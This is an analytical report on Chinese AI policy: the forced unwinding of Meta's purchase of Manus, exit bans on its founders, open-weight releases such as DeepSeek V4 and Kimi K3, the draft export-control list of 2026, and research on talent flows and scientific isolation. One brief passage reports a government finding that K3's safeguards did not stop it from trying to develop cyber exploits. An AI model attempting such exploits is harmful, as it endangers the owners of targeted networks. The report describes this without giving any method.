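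In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Neither side disclosed the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion and some at $2.5 billion.

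On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it and other departments would assess Meta's acquisition of Manus under the rules on export control, technology trade, data transfers, outbound investment and cross-border acquisitions. In March the authorities barred Xiao and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

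On 27 April, the office that reviews foreign investment for security prohibited the investment in Manus and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The announcement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law", according to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026).

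Meta nevertheless complied. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product. Early investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund, then planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete data that some of them had created since the acquisition.

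The timing suggests that the founders' travel depended on this separation. Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* summarises a mid-August Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that China planned to lift their travel bans and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. By 28 September Xiao was in Singapore for the launch of a new version of Manus. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both founders. The bans had lasted about half a year.

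On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had reportedly paid. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined. The company advertised 17 jobs in Beijing, but its overseas headquarters stayed in Singapore, where it still had more than 100 employees in early December.

### The legal grounds for the order

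The order came from the office that applies China's measures on the security review of foreign investment, which have been in force since 2021. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the order as China's first use of the measures to undo a completed deal. The measures require foreign buyers to notify the office before they take control of a business in a sensitive field such as defence, important information technology or "key technologies". Control can mean a majority of shares or enough influence over a company's decisions, staff or technology. A full review has three stages, which can last up to 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the office can extend the last stage.

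If the office prohibits a deal that the parties have already completed, they must sell the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, with no appeal to a court or a higher authority. The parties can influence the decision beforehand by answering questions, changing the deal or accepting conditions. Chambers plausibly infers that such talks probably took place and failed, but neither Beijing nor the companies have published an account of them.

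It is less obvious how these measures applied to an American company buying a Singaporean one. The law covers direct and indirect investment within China. Chambers argues that officials treated the purchase as an indirect investment in a Chinese business because the research, the founders and the early company were Chinese. The research firm Trivium China (2026) wrote the day after the order that the basis for China's jurisdiction was still unknown.

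Chambers and O'Melveny both point to the order's wording. In their translation, it concerns foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", which could mean that officials were considering the whole undertaking and not just the Singapore company. Officials may well have thought this way, but the word is weak evidence because in Xinhua's English version the "project" is the acquisition itself. The argument based on where Manus developed its technology is stronger, though it leaves open how much Chinese research, and how recent, would make a foreign company subject to review.

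Many reports also cite technology exports and data as grounds for the order. TechNode wrote that the parties had reportedly skipped the required export and data filings. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks officials were worried about losing AI technology, data and talent, and about the move to Singapore as a way around Chinese rules (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). These are reasonable guesses at the motive, but the commerce ministry said only that it would assess the deal under the export and data rules, and it has not published a finding that anybody broke them. It is doubtful that the export catalogue covered Manus's technology, because the AI interface entry is limited to Chinese and minority languages and Manus sold mainly to customers abroad.

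According to O'Melveny, regulators had practical reasons for choosing the security review. Export and data rules let them punish a transfer but not reverse a change of ownership. A competition review would have been slow and would have required the regulator to publish its reasoning. The security review allowed a quick decision with no explanation. Since July, the outbound-investment provisions have given Beijing another way to force a sale, aimed at the Chinese founder or investor instead of the foreign buyer.

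No authority appears to have explained the legal basis for the founders' exit bans either. Order No. 841 was not yet in force in March, so officials could not have used its technology ground. The national-security ground in the 2012 exit law is the most likely basis, since it requires no breach of export rules.

### What the order could and could not reverse

Beijing's control over the founders probably helped to enforce the order. In April, Trivium China could not tell what officials could do if the companies ignored it. But the founders were unable to leave China, and they were the two people who mattered most to the business. A buyer of an AI start-up is paying largely for such people. Meta also had its own reasons to cooperate. It is blocked in China but earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers there, mostly companies advertising to people abroad. Neither Meta nor the Chinese government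 has explained why Meta gave way, so it is impossible to say which pressure mattered more.

An exit ban could hold Xiao and Ji only because they were in China in March, and officials had no comparable leverage over the company's foreign employees. Founders planning a similar sale now have a good reason to stay out of China until the deal is finished, and perhaps to bring their families out first.

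The order changed Manus's ownership much more than the location of its know-how. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership. This goes beyond reversing the sale, because Benchmark had led the last investment before it. The core team remains largely abroad. The new jobs in Beijing may bring some know-how back, but adding them was a business decision by a company that wants to sell in China.

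Meta owned Manus for about four months before the order and began integrating it during that time. Returning shares is fairly simple, but Chambers doubts that anyone can fully delete data that two companies have shared or separate teams that have merged. It is even harder to remove what Meta's engineers learned from working with Manus's. If they saw which agent designs had failed, they still know that. How much they learned is not public, and four months may have been too short to learn the things that are hardest to put into words.

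In the autumn of 2026 the Chinese authorities used the review to block the Japanese group SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, because it included operations in China. The two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the sale, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Meta did not have that option with Manus, which had closed its Chinese operations before Meta bought it.

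## Published papers and open model weights

Beijing undid the sale of Manus partly, it seems, to keep AI know-how under Chinese control. Yet DeepSeek and Moonshot post their best models online, where any American competitor can download them, and publish papers on how they built them. Giving away the models only partly contradicts making the engineers ask permission for a holiday abroad, because a release contains only some of the know-how behind a model, and much of the rest is in the engineers' heads.

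### What DeepSeek gave away with V4

DeepSeek released its V4 models in the spring of 2026 and described them in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them for each word. Anybody with enough hardware can run the model privately and train it further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a separate team retrained every parameter of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware.

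A well-equipped foreign lab would probably learn more from the network design. A model normally compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so long documents take a great deal of computation. DeepSeek's V4 compresses its record of the earlier text into far fewer entries, and parts of the network then look up only the most relevant ones. For a text of a million tokens (words or parts of words), this cuts the computation per token to about a quarter of what the company's previous model needed, and the memory for earlier text to about a tenth. A competitor could try the idea on a small model without using DeepSeek's weights.

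The report also explains some of the training. DeepSeek first trained separate models to specialize in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained one model to imitate them all. The company describes two tricks that prevented sudden jumps in error during training, and admits that it does not fully understand why they work. An engineer would once have learned such tricks only by working with someone who knew them.

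In the appendix on testing, DeepSeek used 196 easy factual questions to compare letting V4-Pro search step by step with simply giving it retrieved documents. The step-by-step search won 110 times, lost 43 times and tied 43 times. A company building a search product can use this result to decide which approach to try first.

DeepSeek has not published the training data or most of its failed experiments. Its report gives the amount of data, more than 32 trillion tokens, but does not describe it in enough detail for a reader to rebuild the collection. In its report on V3, an earlier model, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training at about $5.6 million and said this excluded all the previous research and trial runs. A lab that copies the finished design avoids much of the expense of that earlier work, but it may still work for months on an idea that DeepSeek tried and dropped. DeepSeek has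 published some of its infrastructure software, though another lab would have to get it working on its own cluster.

### What travel controls can still protect

An engineer who explains V4's published design over dinner in Vancouver reveals almost nothing. The same engineer could still tell a competitor a good deal about other things:

| Know-how | After the release | What a travelling engineer could add |
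|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Nothing |
| Network design | Public | Why DeepSeek rejected the alternatives |
| Training methods | Partly public | Exact settings and early signs of trouble |
| Training data | Mostly secret | Sources, proportions and filters |
| Failed experiments | Mostly secret | Which ideas to avoid |
| Running a large cluster | Partly public | How to find and fix faults |
| The next model | Secret | Almost everything |

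Travel controls therefore still protect some knowledge after a release. Blocking a short trip protects much less than blocking emigration, because an engineer who takes a job abroad brings everything in the right-hand column and can apply it to new problems. Plans for the next model are valuable only briefly. If DeepSeek intends to publish a design in three months, a leak gives a rival a three-month head start.

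Openness may even make officials more anxious about losing researchers, because it helps foreign employers identify whom to hire. DeepSeek's V3 report names about 200 authors and marks those who had already left the company. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a short-lived advantage, and that the company's real protection was its team and the know-how they had built up. Someone who believes this can willingly release model weights while still worrying a great deal about resignations.

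### Why firms and the state have favoured openness

Chinese companies release open models mostly to win customers. They hope that free models will bring them market share and that they can then sell cloud and support services to businesses that build on the models (BOFIT, 2026). Openness also helps with the chip shortage. A start-up with too few chips struggles to serve users while training its next model (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but other companies can run an open model on their own hardware. Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from companies that run their models this way.

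Open models are not necessarily cheap to use. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that the company did not price K3 as a discount substitute for American models.

Chinese companies also publish model weights because some foreign customers don't trust them with their data. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, whose flagship model was still closed in 2024. Li said that American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company. They can run open weights on their own servers without sending their data to China. Li also said that DeepSeek's R1 persuaded Z.ai's leaders that they could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from it. Fame also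 attracts investors and job applicants, which matters more to a start-up than to a large company like Alibaba.

Outside developers also improve the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That number probably overstates the improvement, since many derivatives are compressed or lightly adjusted copies. A Chinese lab benefits from an outside developer's changes only if the developer publishes them or tells the lab about them.

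The state has its own reasons for allowing open models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing whom Cheung and Wang cite, argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the accompanying technical standards and rules. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that is supposed to help developing countries catch up in AI. China can easily offer those countries open models because anyone can download them.

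Cheung and Wang also mention benefits within China. Chipmakers can tune their products to a published model, and ministries, banks and the army can run it offline on classified data. But these users need only a copy of the weights, which a company could supply under contract without publishing them. The argument for publishing models therefore depends mainly on foreign users, reputation and influence.

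Some companies doubt that they should release their models' weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. The Chinese press reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about income from the API.

### The talks that Reuters disclosed on 7 July 2026

Three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese authorities had spent the previous month discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. The commerce ministry led the meetings, which were attended by officials from the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. None of them answered Reuters' questions, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times.

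Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. Two said officials had not settled the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. The Financial Times separately reported on the ministry's consultations, so the talks probably took place. But only one source, who was anonymous, said officials had discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups.

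It is also unclear what such an offence would add. China's National Security Law of 2015 sets out general duties and contains no prison terms, so the legislature would probably have to change the Criminal Law as well. The Criminal Law already sets a prison term of up to five years, or more in serious cases, for illegally providing trade secrets to a foreign organisation, and it has harsher penalties for state secrets and "intelligence". A special offence might spare prosecutors from proving that stolen material was legally a trade secret. It might also be intended mainly as a warning.

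Two of Reuters' sources linked the talks to Anthropic's Mythos model, which Chinese officials feared Washington might use to find and exploit flaws in Chinese software. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, had already proposed three tiers of rules for such models at a round table held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May. Developers would only have to notify the authorities about basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology that bears directly on national security.

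### What Beijing has decided since

The commerce and science ministries took their first formal step on 16 October, when their joint announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), opened consultation on the 40 additions to the export catalogue. The announcement resembles Chen's tiers but is much less strict about open releases than the July reports suggested it might be.

The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, while AI-assisted searching for software flaws would be restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and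 central government work.

A company that wants to publish a restricted AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence or similar treatment. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Technology that is already public would stay exempt.

A lab that wanted to license a restricted method to one company in Toronto might therefore have to wait for an ordinary export licence, but could publish the same method to everyone with an almost automatic one. Treating the private deal more strictly makes some sense, because it can give one foreign company exclusive use of the method and help from the engineers who developed it, while an open release also reaches Chinese companies. The automatic licence presumably would not cover prohibited technologies, which companies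 cannot export at all.

The draft would also treat installing a restricted closed model on servers overseas as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. The exemption for APIs and apps also covers small versions of a model that run on a customer's device, and it would still let foreign competitors collect answers for distillation.

In the fuller text of the ministry's answers, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. To keep up with AI, officials would need to do this every few months.

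These licensing rules apply only if the ministries adopt them. The duty to register already applies and lasts until a final catalogue replaces it. It covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases where a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner, including transactions already under way on 16 October. Companies have to report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, which is much easier for a contract with a known buyer than for an upload that anyone can download.

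DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax were registered for open releases in October. ChinaTechNews calls this an approval, but the ministries' announcement mentions only registration and gives no grounds for refusing registration. The news shows that the two companies planned to keep releasing models and that officials were happy for people to know it.

The October announcement does not include the new offence or the funding limits, and neither appears to have become law since. A lab that holds state secrets would also need a secrecy review before publishing, even if the export rules allow publication.

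### Whether the companies have changed what they release

Leading firms have so far shown little sign of becoming more secretive because of the talks. On 27 July, less than three weeks after the Reuters report, Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule. Earlier in the year, Alibaba had offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks it probably withheld those weights for commercial reasons, because it wants customers to use its large cloud business. Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. ByteDance was closed before the talks and still is.

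This evidence is incomplete because outsiders seldom learn which models a company has decided not to release. A company can also publish its weights on time but leave details about training out of the report. Comparing successive reports from the same lab might reveal such omissions, but they could reflect commercial caution as easily as official pressure.

Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), interprets the October draft as showing that Beijing could stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now. That seems right, because even a system that grants licences automatically gives officials advance notice of each release and a procedure they could tighten later.

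### The case for restriction and the case against

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published. Gu Lingyun, an academic at Peking University, made this point at the court's round table, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also warns that people can use and modify released weights without oversight. Criminals or foreign governments could turn a Chinese model against Chinese networks. Webster cites a joint American and British government analysis that found K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits, although the leading Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at this. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

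Another argument for restriction is that publishing helps American competitors. Liang reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Suppose a Chinese lab finds a method that doubles what each chip can do. If the method stays secret and every Chinese lab adopts it, China has in effect 10 percent of America's computing power. If the lab publishes it and American labs adopt it too, China is back at 5 percent. This example overstates the benefit of secrecy, because American labs may find the method themselves and Chinese labs also learn from each other's papers. Still, efficiency methods are probably the most valuable thing Chinese companies give away.

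An engineer at Z.ai, who has an interest in the answer, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run them at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. Webster agrees that skills and money matter as well as the model. He adds that officials can require other safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and that American labs will probably encounter any new danger first, which gives Beijing time to stop a release.

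Officials may have little time to hold back a model. When K3 was released, it ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office-style work. Even a lag of a few months should be enough to hold back a particular model, but officials would need to test models before release rather than wait for an accident abroad.

A general ban on releasing models would lose China much of the influence it has gained since R1, because foreign start-ups and universities that depend on Chinese models would keep the versions they have and look elsewhere for the next ones. The weights it protected would be worth little within months. A narrow ban on releasing models with exceptional hacking or biological abilities is much easier to defend, and the October draft is closer to that. The argument for broader restrictions would be stronger if a Chinese company took the overall lead, because American labs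 would then have much more to learn from its weights and reports.

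## What the controls cost research

Controls on know-how can damage a country's own research by driving talented people away or by isolating those who stay from colleagues abroad. For China, there is much better data on both effects from the years before the reported travel restrictions than from the months since.

### Where Chinese-trained researchers work

Many counts of top AI researchers start from NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that accepts only a fifth to a quarter of the papers it receives. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference and recorded where they had studied and where they worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Of those with a first degree from China, 56 percent were studying or working at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones.

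In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) checked where the 100 people in the sample who came from China and were at American institutions had ended up six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so the head count understates what China gained.

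Younger researchers are less likely to leave China. People with a Chinese first degree made up 29 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and nearly half in 2022, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Over the same three years, the share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. The Economist applied the Paulson method to 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 conference and found that half of their almost 4,000 authors had started their careers in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives the same figure.

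The share of authors who started in China therefore rose mostly between 2019 and 2022 and hardly at all afterwards. Officials reportedly began advising AI researchers against trips to the United States only in February 2025, so travel controls cannot explain the rise. The counts leave out people whose employers do not let them publish. Since the leading American companies keep most of their methods secret, the counts probably understate the American share of the very best researchers.

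In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found that only 24 percent had ever had ties to an American institution, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States.

A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, covers seven papers and 356 authors. It traces past affiliations for 271 of the authors, and 145 of those 271 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The 80 authors with some American experience averaged 4,108 citations each, more than any other group in the study.

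Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China, which these figures contradict. Most of the team trained in China, but a good part of its most experienced talent did not. The update has no affiliations for 85 authors, who may well be young and have few publications, so the share of home-trained staff could be higher. The figures also cover only DeepSeek and may not hold for Alibaba or ByteDance.

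### Whether controls make people leave early

Requiring travel approval could encourage ambitious people to leave China before they become important enough to need it. A 23-year-old graduate in Hangzhou can still go to Toronto for a doctorate without permission. If the same person stays and designs a successful training method by the age of 30, they may need permission even for a holiday abroad. Graduates who start their careers at a Chinese company therefore risk losing the option to move abroad just when success has made it most valuable.

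Founders have a similar reason to set up in Singapore before their product becomes well known. Chinese researchers in California have a reason not to return, because if they take a job in Beijing, they cannot be sure they will be able to leave it for another one abroad. Losing these researchers might harm China most, given how much returnees have contributed.

Manus and reportedly some other start-ups moved their headquarters abroad, which is some evidence that founders have behaved this way. But the United States limits American investment in Chinese AI start-ups, so founders who wanted American money also had a reason to move that was unrelated to exit controls. After Order No. 841 took effect, Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, described unease among international companies and investors. This unease doesn't show that they are leaving,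 but investors who worry about a founder's freedom to travel could ask for a company to be based abroad from the start.

Most of the 2026 reporting on people, however, describes talent moving to China. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Yang, for example, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and turned down interest from Apple to try starting a company. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports thousands of Chinese researchers leaving the United States, attracted by bigger research budgets and put off by American hostility.

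These reports show that China is attractive, but they are a poor test of the travel controls' effect. Two of the three appeared within two months of Bloomberg's first report on travel approvals, and an international move usually takes longer than that to plan. Yang made his choice years earlier. The Times Higher Education report covers academics in general, few of whom do work that would put them on a list of leading AI staff.

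China has been much less successful at attracting foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). By then, China had introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants. Exit controls probably explain little of this, because the technology ground in Order No. 841 applies only to Chinese citizens, including returnees who still hold Chinese passports.

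American immigration policy may also be keeping some graduates from leaving China before officials notice them. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, lists shorter visas for science students, more refusals and a new $100,000 fee for the H-1B visas that companies use to hire skilled foreigners. If the United States relaxed these rules, more graduates might leave, and the effect of China's own controls would be easier to see.

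*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a summary of a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher named Li at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. This describes the effect of visa rules well, since famous people can usually get a visa. But China's reported travel approvals restrict the elite and leave students alone. Together, the two governments' policies could restrict nearly everyone, though for different reasons.

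On balance, the evidence from 2026 does not suggest a large exodus. There seems to be no reliable public count of founders or researchers who left because of the controls, and those who did would have good reason to give a different explanation. Better evidence should come from how many Chinese graduates start doctorates abroad in autumn 2027, and from whether senior researchers in America keep accepting job offers from China.

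### What isolation did to earlier science

Scientists in the Allied countries lost touch with those in Germany and its partners when the First World War began in 1914, and an Allied boycott kept them apart until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effect using papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the other side fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of research from home.

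Scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar papers about as much as before. This suggests that they left out newer ones because they did not know about them, rather than out of patriotism.

To find the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. The comparison removes much of the effect of the war's general disruption, which would have affected both groups. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent, and the most productive scientists lost the most papers.

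The 30 percent figure does not apply to AI, because much of the wartime damage came from missing journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. An engineer in Hangzhou can now read a Californian paper within minutes. Iaria and colleagues note that the main difficulty today is identifying frontier research among millions of papers, which is a much smaller problem than waiting 500 days for a journal.

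The war also reduced meetings between scientists, who held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Germany sent 174 mathematicians to their main international congress in 1908 and none in 1920 or 1924. This part of the split resembles a travel restriction, but the study cannot separate the output lost to missed meetings from the output lost to missing journals.

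The effect on top research is more worrying for China, because most of the newest AI know-how is not in any paper and American companies have more of it. A Chinese engineer at a dinner in Vancouver is therefore likely, on average, to learn more than they reveal. A rule that keeps the engineer at home prevents the learning as well as the leaks.

The end of communism in eastern Europe let economists study what happens when a restriction is removed. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, Abramitzky and Sin (2014) used data on 800,000 translations to compare how different flows changed after the collapse. Translations from Western languages into those of communist countries increased fourfold and soon reached Western levels, while translations between those countries' languages fell by two thirds. The catch-up was stronger in applied and social sciences than in other fields, and more complete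 in the satellite and Baltic states than in the rest of the Soviet Union.

A fourfold rise implies that readers had been getting only about a quarter of the translated books they wanted, or at least of those publishers would sell them once they could. But Abramitzky and Sin measured the flow of ideas, not its effect on research. Books are also a poor comparison for AI papers, which Chinese researchers read in English online. The flow recovered quickly, which is encouraging for China, but it is easier to catch up on translated books than to make up for ten years of missed friendships with foreign colleagues.

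Compulsory secrecy can also give companies less reason to invent. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications to be kept secret, about one in 25 of those filed. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied what happened to the applicants. Inventors who received an order could not appeal it or disclose their invention, and faced up to two years in prison for violating the order. The office cancelled nearly all the orders at the end of November 1945.

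Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war by how often their wartime applications had been made secret. Companies with high rates of secrecy orders tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. It is hard to tell whether these companies invented less or only patented less, but Gross thinks the stronger effect on small firms points to less research.

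Gross also searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 word stems for new chemicals and processes that first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. The difference disappeared after that, so the orders had delayed sales of the inventions but probably not prevented them permanently.

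Patents that stayed secret for longer also inspired less later work. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites an earlier version of Gross's research, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, which had stayed hidden for much longer. But the policy achieved its purpose, because new technical terms from secret patents rarely appeared in print before the war ended.

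This study is more relevant to classifying AI work than to travel approval. A lab in Hangzhou with no government customer would resemble the companies that did worst under the American orders. If officials classified its best training method, it might move its engineers to work less likely to attract official attention. A few years of secrecy would also harm AI research more than it harmed work on radar or synthetic rubber, because AI methods go out of date so quickly. But AI companies depend less on patents than chemical companies did, so the size of the effects Gross found is a poor guide to the size of the effects in China.

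### What a missed conference costs

Some of the best evidence on conferences comes from 2012, when Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting shortly before it was due to start. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used 29,142 papers to compare how citations changed around the cancelled meeting with how they changed elsewhere. They concluded that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

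*Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, followed 17,467 academics and found that the cancellation also made them 16 percent less likely to write a paper with another attendee. When conferences did take place, collaborations that began there led to more successful papers, especially between people who had not worked together before or were based in different places. Both are usually true of a Chinese researcher and a Canadian one.

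Political science is a slower and smaller field than AI, where a good paper can have thousands of readers before the conference opens, so the gain of five percentage points is probably too high an estimate for a leading AI company. AI researchers will read DeepSeek's next report whether or not its engineers present it at a conference. An unknown doctoral student benefits more from presenting a paper, but the reported travel-approval rules do not apply to most students.

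The loss of collaborations will probably carry over better, because putting papers online does not introduce researchers to each other. Video calls work well for people who already have a project, but much less well for strangers who would have met by chance in person. But engineers at private companies could not have discussed their most valuable work with a new foreign colleague anyway. They would mostly lose general advice, news about which research directions look promising and, eventually, job offers, which Beijing does not want them to get.

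### Chinese participation and joint papers

Chinese researchers had a larger role at NeurIPS in 2025 than ever before. China overtook the United States in papers presented, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors, ahead of Google. The conference accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers it received, and about 25,000 people attended. The travel advice of early 2025 had no visible effect on the number of Chinese papers.

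The 2026 conference will be harder to interpret. In March its organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar institutions under American sanctions, including well-known Chinese AI companies. Four days later they apologised and withdrew the rule, saying they had linked to the wrong sanctions list. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, which helps decide what counts as scientific achievement, had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. After the apology, it still said it would not count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work.

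One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared officials would consider it politically incorrect. NeurIPS's *Australasian AI Research Gatherings* (2026) lists the Sydney meeting for 6 to 12 December, so the number of Chinese researchers attending is not yet known. If few attend, the boycott will be as plausible an explanation as the need for travel approval, and difficulty getting Australian visas may also contribute.

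IJCAI, another large AI conference, took place in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* ("IJCAI 2026 in review"), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports more than 4,000 papers from China, over 60 percent of all submissions. The conference accepted 541 of them. China also had the most registered participants, with 669, two more than Germany.

However, Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers at the venue than the registrations suggested. An Bo, a deputy chair of the programme committee, blamed this largely on strict officials at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many visas. He did not mention Chinese exit controls, though his explanation may not cover everyone who stayed away. The organisers are considering special arrangements to help Chinese participants at the 2027 meeting in Kyoto.

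The Chinese computing society had recently moved IJCAI from its top category to the one below, which can make a paper there less useful for promotion. Chinese researchers still submitted thousands of papers there. This suggests that official disapproval has a limited effect on where they publish, although a lower ranking is milder than the open boycott of NeurIPS.

The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that cooperation between China and the United States in AI peaked in 2019. Chinese research kept growing as cooperation declined. Authors based in China wrote 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher in the field, put out in 2025.

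### Chinese controls and foreign barriers

China's travel restrictions can't have started the fall in joint papers, because cooperation peaked six years before officials reportedly began warning AI researchers about American trips. American pressure began earlier than those warnings. From 2018 the US government restricted or delayed student visas and, under its China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies, prosecuted scholars of Chinese heritage. Many of those prosecutions collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

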